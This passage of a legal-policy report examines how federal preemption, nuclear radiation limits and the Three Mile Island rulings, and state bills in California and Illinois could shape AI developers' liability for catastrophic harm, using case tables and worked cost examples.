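| Case | Did a preemption clause cover the suit? | What federal officials had decided | Result |
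|---|---|---|---|
| Geier (2000) | No | They wanted a mix of restraints, introduced gradually | Blocked |
| Riegel (2008) | Yes | They had approved this device's design and label after a detailed review | Blocked |
| Wyeth (2009) | No | They had approved the label but barely considered the injection method | Allowed |
| Williamson (2011) | No | They thought shoulder belts in inner rear seats cost too much | Allowed |
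| Durnell (2026) | Yes | They had repeatedly found that no cancer warning was needed | Blocked |

Congress's wording explains most of these results. Where a preemption clause covered the suit, a careful federal review of the relevant danger was enough to block it. Without such a clause, the company had to show that officials wanted the safeguard left out, and only Honda did.

### Would an approved AI risk level block a lawsuit?

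Suppose again that a federal agency approves a model with a one in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a disaster, and the statute has no preemption clause. The approved figure is a maximum, so the developer could have installed the $100,000 monitoring tool without breaking any federal rule. A lawsuit would not obstruct the agency's work either, unless officials had some reason for wanting the tool left out. Under Wyeth and Williamson, the residents would probably get their trial.

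A more deliberate policy could change that. For example, officials might want hospitals and power companies to use a model's full hacking abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems, and so might refuse to require a filter that would block those abilities. If criminals then misused the model, a claim that the developer should have added the filter would conflict with that policy, as Geier's claim did. The developer would also have a better case if the agency had approved a specific set of safeguards and forbidden any change without permission, because it could then argue that federal law had prevented it from adding the filter.

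An express preemption clause would matter far more than either of these. If Congress copied the wording it used for devices and pesticides, a court would have to decide whether the approval was a "requirement" and whether the lawsuit would impose anything beyond it. An agency that merely received a developer's safety framework would have required very little, much like the shorter route for medical devices. Approval of a particular model after months of testing would be much closer to Riegel.

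An approved number falls somewhere in between. The developer must stay below a certain risk, and a verdict that it should have gone lower arguably adds to that requirement. A footnote in Durnell would help the developer. In it, the majority reasoned that Durnell's claim would fail even if Monsanto had been free to add a cancer warning, because the EPA had not required one. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, it would not matter under an express preemption clause that the developer could have made its model safer. But the footnote was only a fallback argument, and judges might give it less weight when the agency approved a number without considering the safeguard in question.

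Preemption would still have limits. Under the reasoning in Bates, an approval that examined only biological risk should not block a suit over a cyberattack. People could also bring parallel claims if the developer broke the terms of its approval. Proving that the developer had switched off a required safeguard would be fairly easy, whereas proving that a model's risk had exceeded one in 1,000 would be very hard. A detailed approval would therefore make it easier to sue a developer that did less than it had promised, though it would also make it harder to argue that the developer should have done more.

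The savings clause in vehicle law did not preserve Geier's lawsuit, so legislators who want to preserve lawsuits over AI would need both a savings clause and language ruling out conflict preemption. In Durnell, Justice Thomas joined the majority opinion in full but raised a more basic doubt about whether an agency's decision is one of the "Laws" covered by the Supremacy Clause. If other justices agreed, an official's approval of a risk level might not preempt anything unless Congress wrote the level into the statute.

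### Attempts to displace state AI law without a federal standard

In all five cases, federal officials had at least regulated the product's safety. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have considered overriding state AI laws and putting little or nothing in their place.

The most sweeping proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters attached to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' memo from the Senate Commerce Committee, reproduces one draft, which would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI systems. A general law could still have imposed requirements on AI if it treated other systems with comparable functions "in the same manner".

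Opponents argued that this exception would rarely apply, because AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine. They expected families to lose the right to sue over deaths caused by self-driving cars or medical AI. This was probably too pessimistic, since a court could have held that ordinary negligence law treats AI and older software alike. But the draft listed "civil liability" among the requirements it restricted, so developers would certainly have argued that it blocked such lawsuits. If they had won, they would have been protected without the federal review that Medtronic's catheter had to pass.

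After the Senate vote, the White House tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not displace any state law by itself; the task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal statute does so. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, similarly wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each step the administration took.

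On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. EPIC said the framework offered little protection.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Wyeth gives EPIC's argument considerable support, because the FDA's 2006 preamble was also an agency's opinion on preemption. Unlike the FDA, the FTC invited comments, but a policy statement still lacks the force of a regulation. A company claiming preemption would need to identify a federal rule that it could not obey while also obeying Colorado's law, or a federal purpose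 that Colorado's law obstructed.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. Whatever the legislators' reasons, Colorado's example shows that a state can scale back its law without a court ruling that federal law requires it to.

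Industry groups argue for preemption mostly on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The complaint about inconsistency is more persuasive. Matt Schruers, the association's president, pointed out that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

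*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December at which both Schruers and Butler spoke. Butler accepted that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He objected even to one federal proposal's three-year limit on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

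Fiefia's division of labour would put frontier developers under federal law for the disasters that risk levels cover. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding certain obligations for these developers, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Schruers expected some federal movement, but neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. As of late November 2026, no court had ruled on the FTC's theory, and the commission's statement was still a proposal.

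## What happened when nuclear radiation limits became the legal standard of care?

Nuclear safety is the usual example of a field that federal law closes to the states. It is also the closest precedent for using an official number to decide lawsuits. Since 1957, federal regulators have limited how much radiation a nuclear plant may expose its neighbours to. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a federal appeals court used those limits to decide whether the plant's operators had taken enough care.

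### Capped liability and shared insurance

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Their representatives said a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would have to leave the industry unless Congress limited their liability for one. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so and provided federal money to help compensate victims. Today the operators fund most of this protection themselves. Each buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all large reactors must contribute to a shared pool. Their liability ends when the pool runs out, although Congress could then vote for more compensation.

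In 1988 Congress moved lawsuits over nuclear incidents into federal court. It told judges to apply the law of the state where the incident happened "unless such law is inconsistent" with federal law. Courts still disagree about whether a state's ordinary negligence rules are inconsistent with federal radiation limits.

Four years earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, discovered in 1974 that she and her apartment were contaminated with plutonium. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued the company on behalf of her estate. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could punish a company over nuclear safety. In Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984), the justices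 rejected this argument five to four. The majority saw some tension between federal control of nuclear safety and damages under state law, but concluded that Congress had accepted it.

### The Three Mile Island rulings

More than 2,000 people claimed that radiation from Three Mile Island had injured them. In 1991 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that federal law determined how much care the operators owed them, because a separate state duty would interfere with federal regulation. The court left open which federal rules set that duty.

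In 1979, regulations limited the dose to anyone outside a plant to 0.5 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological effect.) They also capped the concentration of more than 100 radioactive substances in the air and water leaving the site. Separately, operators had to make every reasonable effort to keep exposures and releases "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), considering the available technology, the cost of improvements and the benefits to public health. ALARA resembles the British ALARP rule but lacks its test of gross disproportion. Regulators had published design guides with figures far below the legal limits, and a plant designed to meet them satisfied ALARA's design requirements.

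The trial judge combined these rules. An operator that stayed within the design guides was safe from liability, and one that exceeded the legal limits had breached its duty. If releases fell between the two, a jury would decide whether the operator had used its best efforts to reduce them.

On appeal, Judge Scirica (1995), in *In re TMI*, rejected the middle part. The regulations stated that the design guides were not "radiation protection standards". He was also concerned that juries would end up setting safety levels plant by plant, a job Congress had reserved for federal regulators. Asking whether a plant had kept releases as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) is much like asking whether it had been negligent, and an operator acting in good faith could not have known beforehand what a jury would accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could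 still penalise a plant that neglected ALARA, but injured people could not rely on the standard in court.

The ruling also helped the claimants. The operators admitted that radioactivity at the site boundary had exceeded the limits, but said the excess had reached only the plant's own island, part of the river and some uninhabited islands. Scirica held that the operators had broken their duty when the radiation left the site, whether or not anybody was there. The claimants therefore did not have to prove that their own doses had exceeded the limit, or that the operators had been careless in any other way. They still had to prove that radiation from the accident had reached them and made them ill.

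Proving that radiation had caused a cancer was very hard, because about one in five Americans dies of a solid cancer anyway. In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld judgment against ten claimants chosen as test cases, whose expert evidence had not established a high enough dose. Others lost because they had sued too late. According to Judge McKee's 1999 opinion, the court had earlier upheld the dismissal of 42 claims. Some claimants had filed in Mississippi because it allowed six years to sue, while Pennsylvania allowed two, but the 1988 law made Pennsylvania's rules apply.

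Lawsuits could still have cost the operators far more than the regulators did. The NRC wanted to fine them $725,000, but the law capped fines at $25,000 a month, so it fined them $155,000. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995) summarises a companion case in which the Third Circuit also held that the claimants could seek punitive damages.

The court applied the limits from 1979, even though the NRC had tightened them by the time of the ruling. In 1991 the NRC cut the yearly limit for the public from 0.5 to 0.1 rem, partly on the basis of recommendations that an international commission had published in 1977. A plant that gave a neighbour 0.3 rem in 1979 had therefore stayed within the limit, although that dose was three times the limit set in 1991. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if officials approved a risk level and later decided it was too lenient.

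### The courts divide

Other appeals courts followed the Third Circuit in treating federal rules as a company's whole duty. In 1994 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a nuclear plant worker who had sued Commonwealth Edison, holding that NRC regulations were "the sole measure" of the company's duty (NRC, 1994). By 2024, five appeals courts had taken this position.

The Eighth Circuit then disagreed. Sisters Nikki Mazzocchio and Angela Kraus believe that radioactive waste from sites near Coldwater Creek, in the St. Louis area, gave them cancer. They sued several companies and the city's airport authority for negligence, among other claims. The defendants argued that the sisters had to show a breach of the federal dose limits. In 2023 the trial court rejected this argument because the Price-Anderson Act contained no such standard of care. Judge Arnold (2024), writing for the Eighth Circuit, also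 let the case continue, though the sisters still have to prove their claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *St. Louis Airport, Cotter Corp. Must Face Nuclear Disposal Suit* (2024), the judges saw no persuasive reason in the earlier rulings to disregard the Act's plain text.

The defendants asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) acknowledged that the federal government controls the whole field of nuclear safety, but advised the justices not to take the case. They declined it on 18 May 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) reported. The same release of radiation can therefore have different legal consequences in different states:

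| Radiation released | Trial judge in Pennsylvania (1994) | Third Circuit (1995) | Eighth Circuit (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the design guides | No breach | No breach | State law decides |
| Above the guides but within the legal limits | Breach if the operator did not use its best efforts | No breach | State law decides |
| Above the legal limits | Breach | Breach | State law decides |

The National Law Review describes compliance with the radiation limits as a "safe harbor" in the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits and says companies' liability elsewhere will depend partly on location. A similar split over AI would be more awkward, because a developer usually releases the same model in every state.

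The Third Circuit's reading is better policy for a company that needs to know its obligations in advance, but the Eighth Circuit's is closer to the Act's text. Congress told courts to start from state law and did not say that the dose limits were the only duty.

### How much did ALARA achieve?

Nuclear plants expose their neighbours to far less radiation than the law allows. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), an article critical of the rules, puts the dose from living within a few miles of a plant at about 0.1 millirem a year. The limit is 100 millirem, a thousand times higher. Regulators predicted in the 1970s rules that plants following their ALARA specifications would release only "small percentages" of the permitted amounts.

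The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, fifty times the limit for the public. The NRC set it in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. The limit is therefore an official risk tolerance, expressed as a dose. International experts had by then recommended an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC did not adopt that figure, and in 2012 its commissioners again declined to pursue a lower limit. Reactor workers' average doses have nevertheless fallen since the 1970s to a small fraction of 5 rem, which the limit alone cannot explain.

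ALARA is a plausible explanation, because it gave inspectors grounds to question an avoidable dose even when the plant was within the limit. But the rule applied to every American plant, so there is no comparison group with the same limits but without ALARA. Companies also had other reasons to reduce doses. A worker who reaches the annual limit cannot do more radiation work that year, so high doses force a plant to hire extra staff. Plants also learned to do maintenance faster and to keep radioactive material out of their pipes, and some of those improvements would probably have happened without ALARA.

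The NRC reports that plants differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their benchmarks are generally higher than the agency's own. It concludes that ALARA has pushed companies beyond what is reasonable. This suggests that ALARA did change companies' behaviour, although some may have chosen higher benchmarks for other reasons, such as relations with their workforce. The low doses near power plants are weaker evidence, because the design guides gave engineers a second set of numbers to aim for, and a vague duty to do better might not have worked without them.

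### The move to abolish ALARA

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. Under that model, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, and no dose is entirely safe. The order called the model flawed and asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning doses below which regulators could treat radiation as harmless.

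The NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the linear model because the agency could find no accepted replacement. The agency also rejected a determinate limit for cancer, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below what workers may receive in a year. But it proposed to delete ALARA from its regulations, arguing that ALARA gave companies no clear point at which they had done enough and that inspectors could enforce it inconsistently.

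Under the replacement, which the NRC calls a "graded approach", protective measures become stricter as doses rise past set levels toward the limit. For example, a plant might need extra shielding or more detailed work plans. These measures are meant to keep doses from exceeding the limit, whereas ALARA required companies to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce doses even when they were already below it.

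Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh comparing ALARA to a rule that drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road must also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. In reply, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said that abandoning the rule would remove companies' incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Nieh's objection is essentially Scirica's, but his example is a poor one because ordinary negligence law does require drivers to slow down in fog, even if the speed limit is 55. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, defended the original idea behind ALARA but acknowledged that people disagree about what is reasonable.

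Nieh has repeatedly said that the limits are not changing. The standard limits of 5 rem and 0.1 rem would stay, but the proposal would let some workers exceed the annual limit if their doses stay below a multi-year cap. Companies could also apply for higher limits for members of the public. The cost savings look modest for existing plants. The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every benefit. Nieh told reporters that he expects no major changes at existing large reactors, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. He expects the main benefit to be faster design and construction of new, smaller reactors.

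The NRC accepted comments until 31 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that officials planned to issue final rules in November, and the new rules could take effect early in 2027. The proposal was not yet final in October 2026. The Department of Energy has already removed ALARA from its own regulations, which cover its reactors and those that contractors run for it.

In the Third Circuit, abolishing ALARA would not affect people's right to compensation, because their claims could never rely on ALARA there. But it would end the NRC's power to enforce ALARA, which was the main legal pressure on operators to reduce radiation further than the limits require. The limits would then be much closer to all the law requires. In the Eighth Circuit, people could still argue under state law that a plant within the limits should have done more.

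### Which lessons apply to AI?

The operators of Three Mile Island admitted exceeding the limits because radiation could be measured at the site boundary. An approved probability of an AI disaster couldn't be checked this way, since it would come from experts' judgments about how a model might behave and who might misuse it. Injured people could therefore rarely prove a breach, whereas the federal standard at Three Mile Island at least settled that the operators were at fault.

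Nuclear engineers also estimate the probability of a serious accident, but Scirica did not base the standard of care on whether the chance of a meltdown had been acceptable in 1979. The nuclear cases are therefore a precedent for limits on a measured release, but only a loose one for approved probabilities. A closer equivalent for AI would be a rule about an event that a court can verify, such as a developer losing control of the files that make up a dangerous model. Legislators could treat such a loss as a breach however careful the developer had been.

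Price-Anderson would be easier to copy than the dose limits. Frontier developers might also ask Congress to limit their liability for a disaster they consider very unlikely, and a shared insurance pool would provide some money for the victims. But only a handful of frontier developers could pay into a pool, and nobody knows how large the worst AI accident might be. A cap that covers a plausible reactor accident might cover only a small part of the damage from an engineered pandemic.

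ALARA's history also matters for any AI law that blocks negligence suits and relies on a regulator to push developers to reduce risk below the approved level. The NRC proposed removing ALARA after a single executive order, but its removal would not restore the negligence claims that the Third Circuit took away in the 1990s. An AI law could avoid this problem by letting injured people sue for negligence again if the government abolished the regulator's duty to push for lower risk.

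## Which AI bills offered legal protection in exchange for compliance?

Since 2025, legislators in Washington, California and Illinois have proposed bills that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits, mainly in exchange for publishing documents or passing a private audit. Only California's bill became law, and legislators removed nearly all of its protection first. Congress also limited nuclear operators' liability, but those operators now pay into a pool for victims.

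### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The bill, *S. 2081* (U.S. Senate, 2025), dealt with everyday mistakes rather than catastrophes. It would have made a developer immune from civil liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used its AI product to serve a client and the product made an error.

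In return, the developer had to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards, and the model specification sets out the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and had to justify each redaction in writing. It also had to tell professionals about the product's known failures and which uses it suited.

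A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct lost the immunity, and people could still sue over fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer could also lose the immunity by letting its documents go out of date. Suppose it discovered on 1 March that its product confused two drugs with similar names. It had until 31 March to update the documents. If a doctor relied on the product and harmed a patient on 10 April because the developer had not published the warning, the patient could sue the developer, but a patient harmed on 15 March normally could not.

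The bill's findings give two reasons for this exchange. Uncertainty about liability was slowing the use of AI in professional work, and professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, which they can't do without information from the developer. The exchange makes sense for mistakes that a careful doctor would catch, but it works badly for those no doctor could catch, because the patient might have no claim against either the doctor, who took reasonable care, or the developer, who is immune.

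The bill also did not require the developer to fix a flaw it had disclosed, although leaving a serious one in place might count as recklessness. No official would have checked the documents. A model card only had to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin one would have been enough if every company published thin ones.

The immunity would have expressly overridden state law. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and had not become law by 1 December 2025, when it was supposed to take effect.

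### California's SB 813

In 2025 California legislators replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, with a plan for certifying AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. Each certifier would have to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified, including the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping their developer's control.

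Certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The developer would only have had to show that the model was certified when the injury happened. A later version reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the January 2026 rewrite dropped the presumption. In that rewrite, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, proposed a state commission that would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs).

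| Version of SB 813 | What the assessor had to judge | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version (2025) | Whether the model met a plan for "acceptable" mitigation of risk | Affirmative defence |
| Next version | The same | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 rewrite | Whether mitigation measures were adequate | None stated |
| June 2026 | Whether the level of risk was "appropriate" | None stated |
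| Enacted, September 2026 | How large the risks are and how to measure them | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Legislators therefore removed both parts of the original exchange. The June version of the bill still required an IVO to be able to verify that a model's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose, its likely misuses and the people it affected. The final law requires expertise in assessing risk, but does not require anyone to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

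The last row of the table comes from an amendment described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the amendment makes the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps this clause.

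The clause is close to the ordinary rule for compliance evidence, so it adds little in a negligence case. An audit can help mitigate a company's liability, as Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) points out, but in most negligence suits the developer could have shown the jury its audit even without the clause. The clause might matter more under strict product liability, where the Grimshaw court held that industry custom was irrelevant. A developer could now argue that the legislature has made audits relevant to such claims.

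The clause can also help the claimant, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. If an auditor had recommended the monitoring tool in the chemical plant example, the residents could show the jury the audit. But the law creates no liability merely because a developer fell short of one of its standards, so the residents probably could not use a failed audit to establish negligence per se.

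It's not yet clear which audits will qualify. The summer version required a state commission to publish safety standards, but the final law only requires the Government Operations Agency to consider existing standards and publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026 and, according to Mondaq, issued an order nine days later that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the agency must state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system.

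Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, sponsored the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis also lists the Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and other advocacy groups as supporters. By then, the bill contained no defence or presumption. The trade association TechNet objected to a separate Californian standard, and the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could judge AI in every industry. The final law has no commission, but another trade association, the Business Software Alliance, still opposed it. OpenAI supported it, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

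### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill offered much more protection and required much less. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a frontier developer would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that happened in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

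The shield therefore applied only when the harm was very large. If a model helped someone create a virus that killed 99 people, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but with 100 deaths they would have to prove at least recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The shield might not have covered the chemical plant fire, despite its $1 billion cost, because hackers directed the attack and did not use a chemical weapon. If the hackers had given one instruction and left AI agents to do the rest, the developer would probably have argued that the shield applied.

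To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a report summarising its tests. The protocol had to cover testing, safeguards, cybersecurity and the thresholds at which the developer would consider the risk critical, but the developer chose those thresholds. A lenient threshold would have given the developer the same protection as a strict one, unless the leniency amounted to recklessness. The developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

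The bill required a developer to describe how it would monitor a model for critical harm, but legal protection depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer that ignored its monitoring plan after release would therefore have kept the protection unless a court found it reckless.

#### Credit for EU and federal arrangements

A developer that already had a similar protocol could also satisfy the Illinois conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by signing an agreement with a US federal agency. Under that agreement, the developer would give the agency access to its models, help evaluate them and let the agency publish information about released models. Compliance with a similar law in another state would also count. The whole Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping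 rules.

Under the federal route, a developer would meet the bill's conditions even if officials tested its model, concluded that it was dangerous and published a warning. A developer that then released the model might well look reckless, but claimants would have to prove recklessness. The wording was also loose, because a developer that took either route would be "deemed to have complied" with a subsection that contains both the publication duties and the ban on reckless conduct. A court would probably have read this as covering only the publication duties, which matches the bill's synopsis.

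OpenAI had already asked California for similar treatment in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from its chief global affairs officer to Newsom about using international and federal safety frameworks to satisfy state law. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the critic nomadsvagabonds argued that the request became harder to justify after legislators removed mandatory third-party audits from SB 53, California's transparency law, because this left less of a burden for a safe harbor to relieve.

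#### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create friction "without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land (2026). A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill, although the company would presumably have qualified for the liability shield too. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, as saying that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused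 a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Legal scholars also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that strict liability is the usual rule for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove when AI was involved. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

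PPC Land also reports a poll by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group's policy director described it, did not mention the conditions for the exemption, so the poll provides little evidence about support for an exemption with stricter conditions.

Cunningham soon backed away from the shield, writing in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official history, shows that senators extended its deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. That month, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that OpenAI "may have seen which way the wind is blowing". Both companies later supported SB 315, a transparency and auditing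 law that Illinois enacted in July, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported.

### Is protection a fair price for an audit?

OpenAI's argument about inconsistent state rules is a reason for states to adopt the same requirements, but not for any of them to remove liability. Two other arguments more directly support offering legal protection in exchange for compliance. A developer that knows what it must do to avoid a ruinous lawsuit can plan, borrow and buy insurance more easily. And if audits are voluntary, most developers need some reason to pay for one and let outsiders examine their work.

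The chemical plant example shows how large that reason might have to be. Suppose an audit costs $300,000 a year and the monitoring tool costs $100,000, as before. The claimants' chances are still 80% without special protection, 50% against a presumption and zero against a full defence. These figures are invented, and they assume that installing the tool does not change the claimants' chances.

| Developer's choice | Audit | Tool | Expected damages | Total per year |
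|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, installs the tool | $0 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Audit earns a presumption, installs the tool | $300,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Audit earns a full defence, auditor requires the tool | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Audit earns a full defence, auditor does not require the tool | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

The presumption is too weak to make an audit worth the price for this developer. The full defence is strong enough, but with it the public depends on the auditor to require the tool. If the auditor does not, the developer saves money and the expected harm doubles from $500,000 to $1 million a year.

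Auditors may not yet know enough to insist on the right precautions. Four trade associations that opposed AB 1405, the California bill that now requires AI auditors to register, called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They had their own reasons for saying so, but the weakness they described also makes it risky to let an audit end a lawsuit. According to PPC Land, Weil said that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but experts have not reached that kind of agreement about AI.

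Some risk remains even after a good audit, and if compliance is a full defence, the victims of the remaining accidents get nothing from the developer. The nuclear scheme sets aside money for victims, and insurance pools paid roughly $71 million for claims and litigation after Three Mile Island. SB 3444 had no fund or insurance requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to estimate the risks.

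Legislators can also mandate audits without offering anything in return, as Illinois's SB 315 does by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The argument that developers need an incentive is therefore strongest where a legislature cannot or will not require audits.

### A narrower safe harbor

Mandatory audits still leave developers with a reason to hide problems from the auditor. Each violation the auditor records could help a regulator impose a fine or a claimant win a lawsuit, so a cautious company might restrict the auditor's access or avoid putting its own doubts in writing. A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing proposed addressing this with a safe harbor limited to violations that an audit finds and the company discloses.

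Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer skipped one of the biological weapons tests in its safety framework. With this kind of safe harbor, the developer could report the omission without being punished for it. It would have no protection for a violation it concealed, and no general defence if its model later caused a disaster. SB 813's original certificate would have protected the developer from liability for injuries unrelated to the problems the certifier examined.

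The effect of protecting companies that disclose violations depends on what they must do after disclosure and whose right to take legal action is limited. If only the regulator gives up its fine, injured people can still sue and may gain a useful record of the violation. If the protection extends to private lawsuits, a developer could report a dangerous fault, leave it unrepaired and cite the report in court. A deadline for fixing the fault would prevent this, as would limiting the protection to harm that happened before the deadline.

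### Bills that would increase liability

Other proposals would extend developers' liability rather than limit it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published model bills of this kind for legislators to adapt. According to Munis, Weil has also helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island with bills that have the same aim.

The chemical plant example shows the case for this approach. A tool that costs $450,000 halves the risk, which prevents $500,000 of harm. If the claimants win only 80% of the time, the tool saves the developer $400,000 in damages, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If the claimants always recovered their full losses, the developer would save money by installing it.

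This works only if the developer can pay for a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $200 million has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $200 million or $1 billion, whatever the statute requires. Greater liability may therefore need an insurance requirement as much as a safe harbor does, and neither approach gives the public a reason to trust a risk level that no official has examined. The House's FRONTIER Act would involve the federal government in decisions about risk levels. It would also combine licensed IVOs with immunity, reviving the exchange that California abandoned.

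## How would the FRONTIER Act decide what risk is acceptable?

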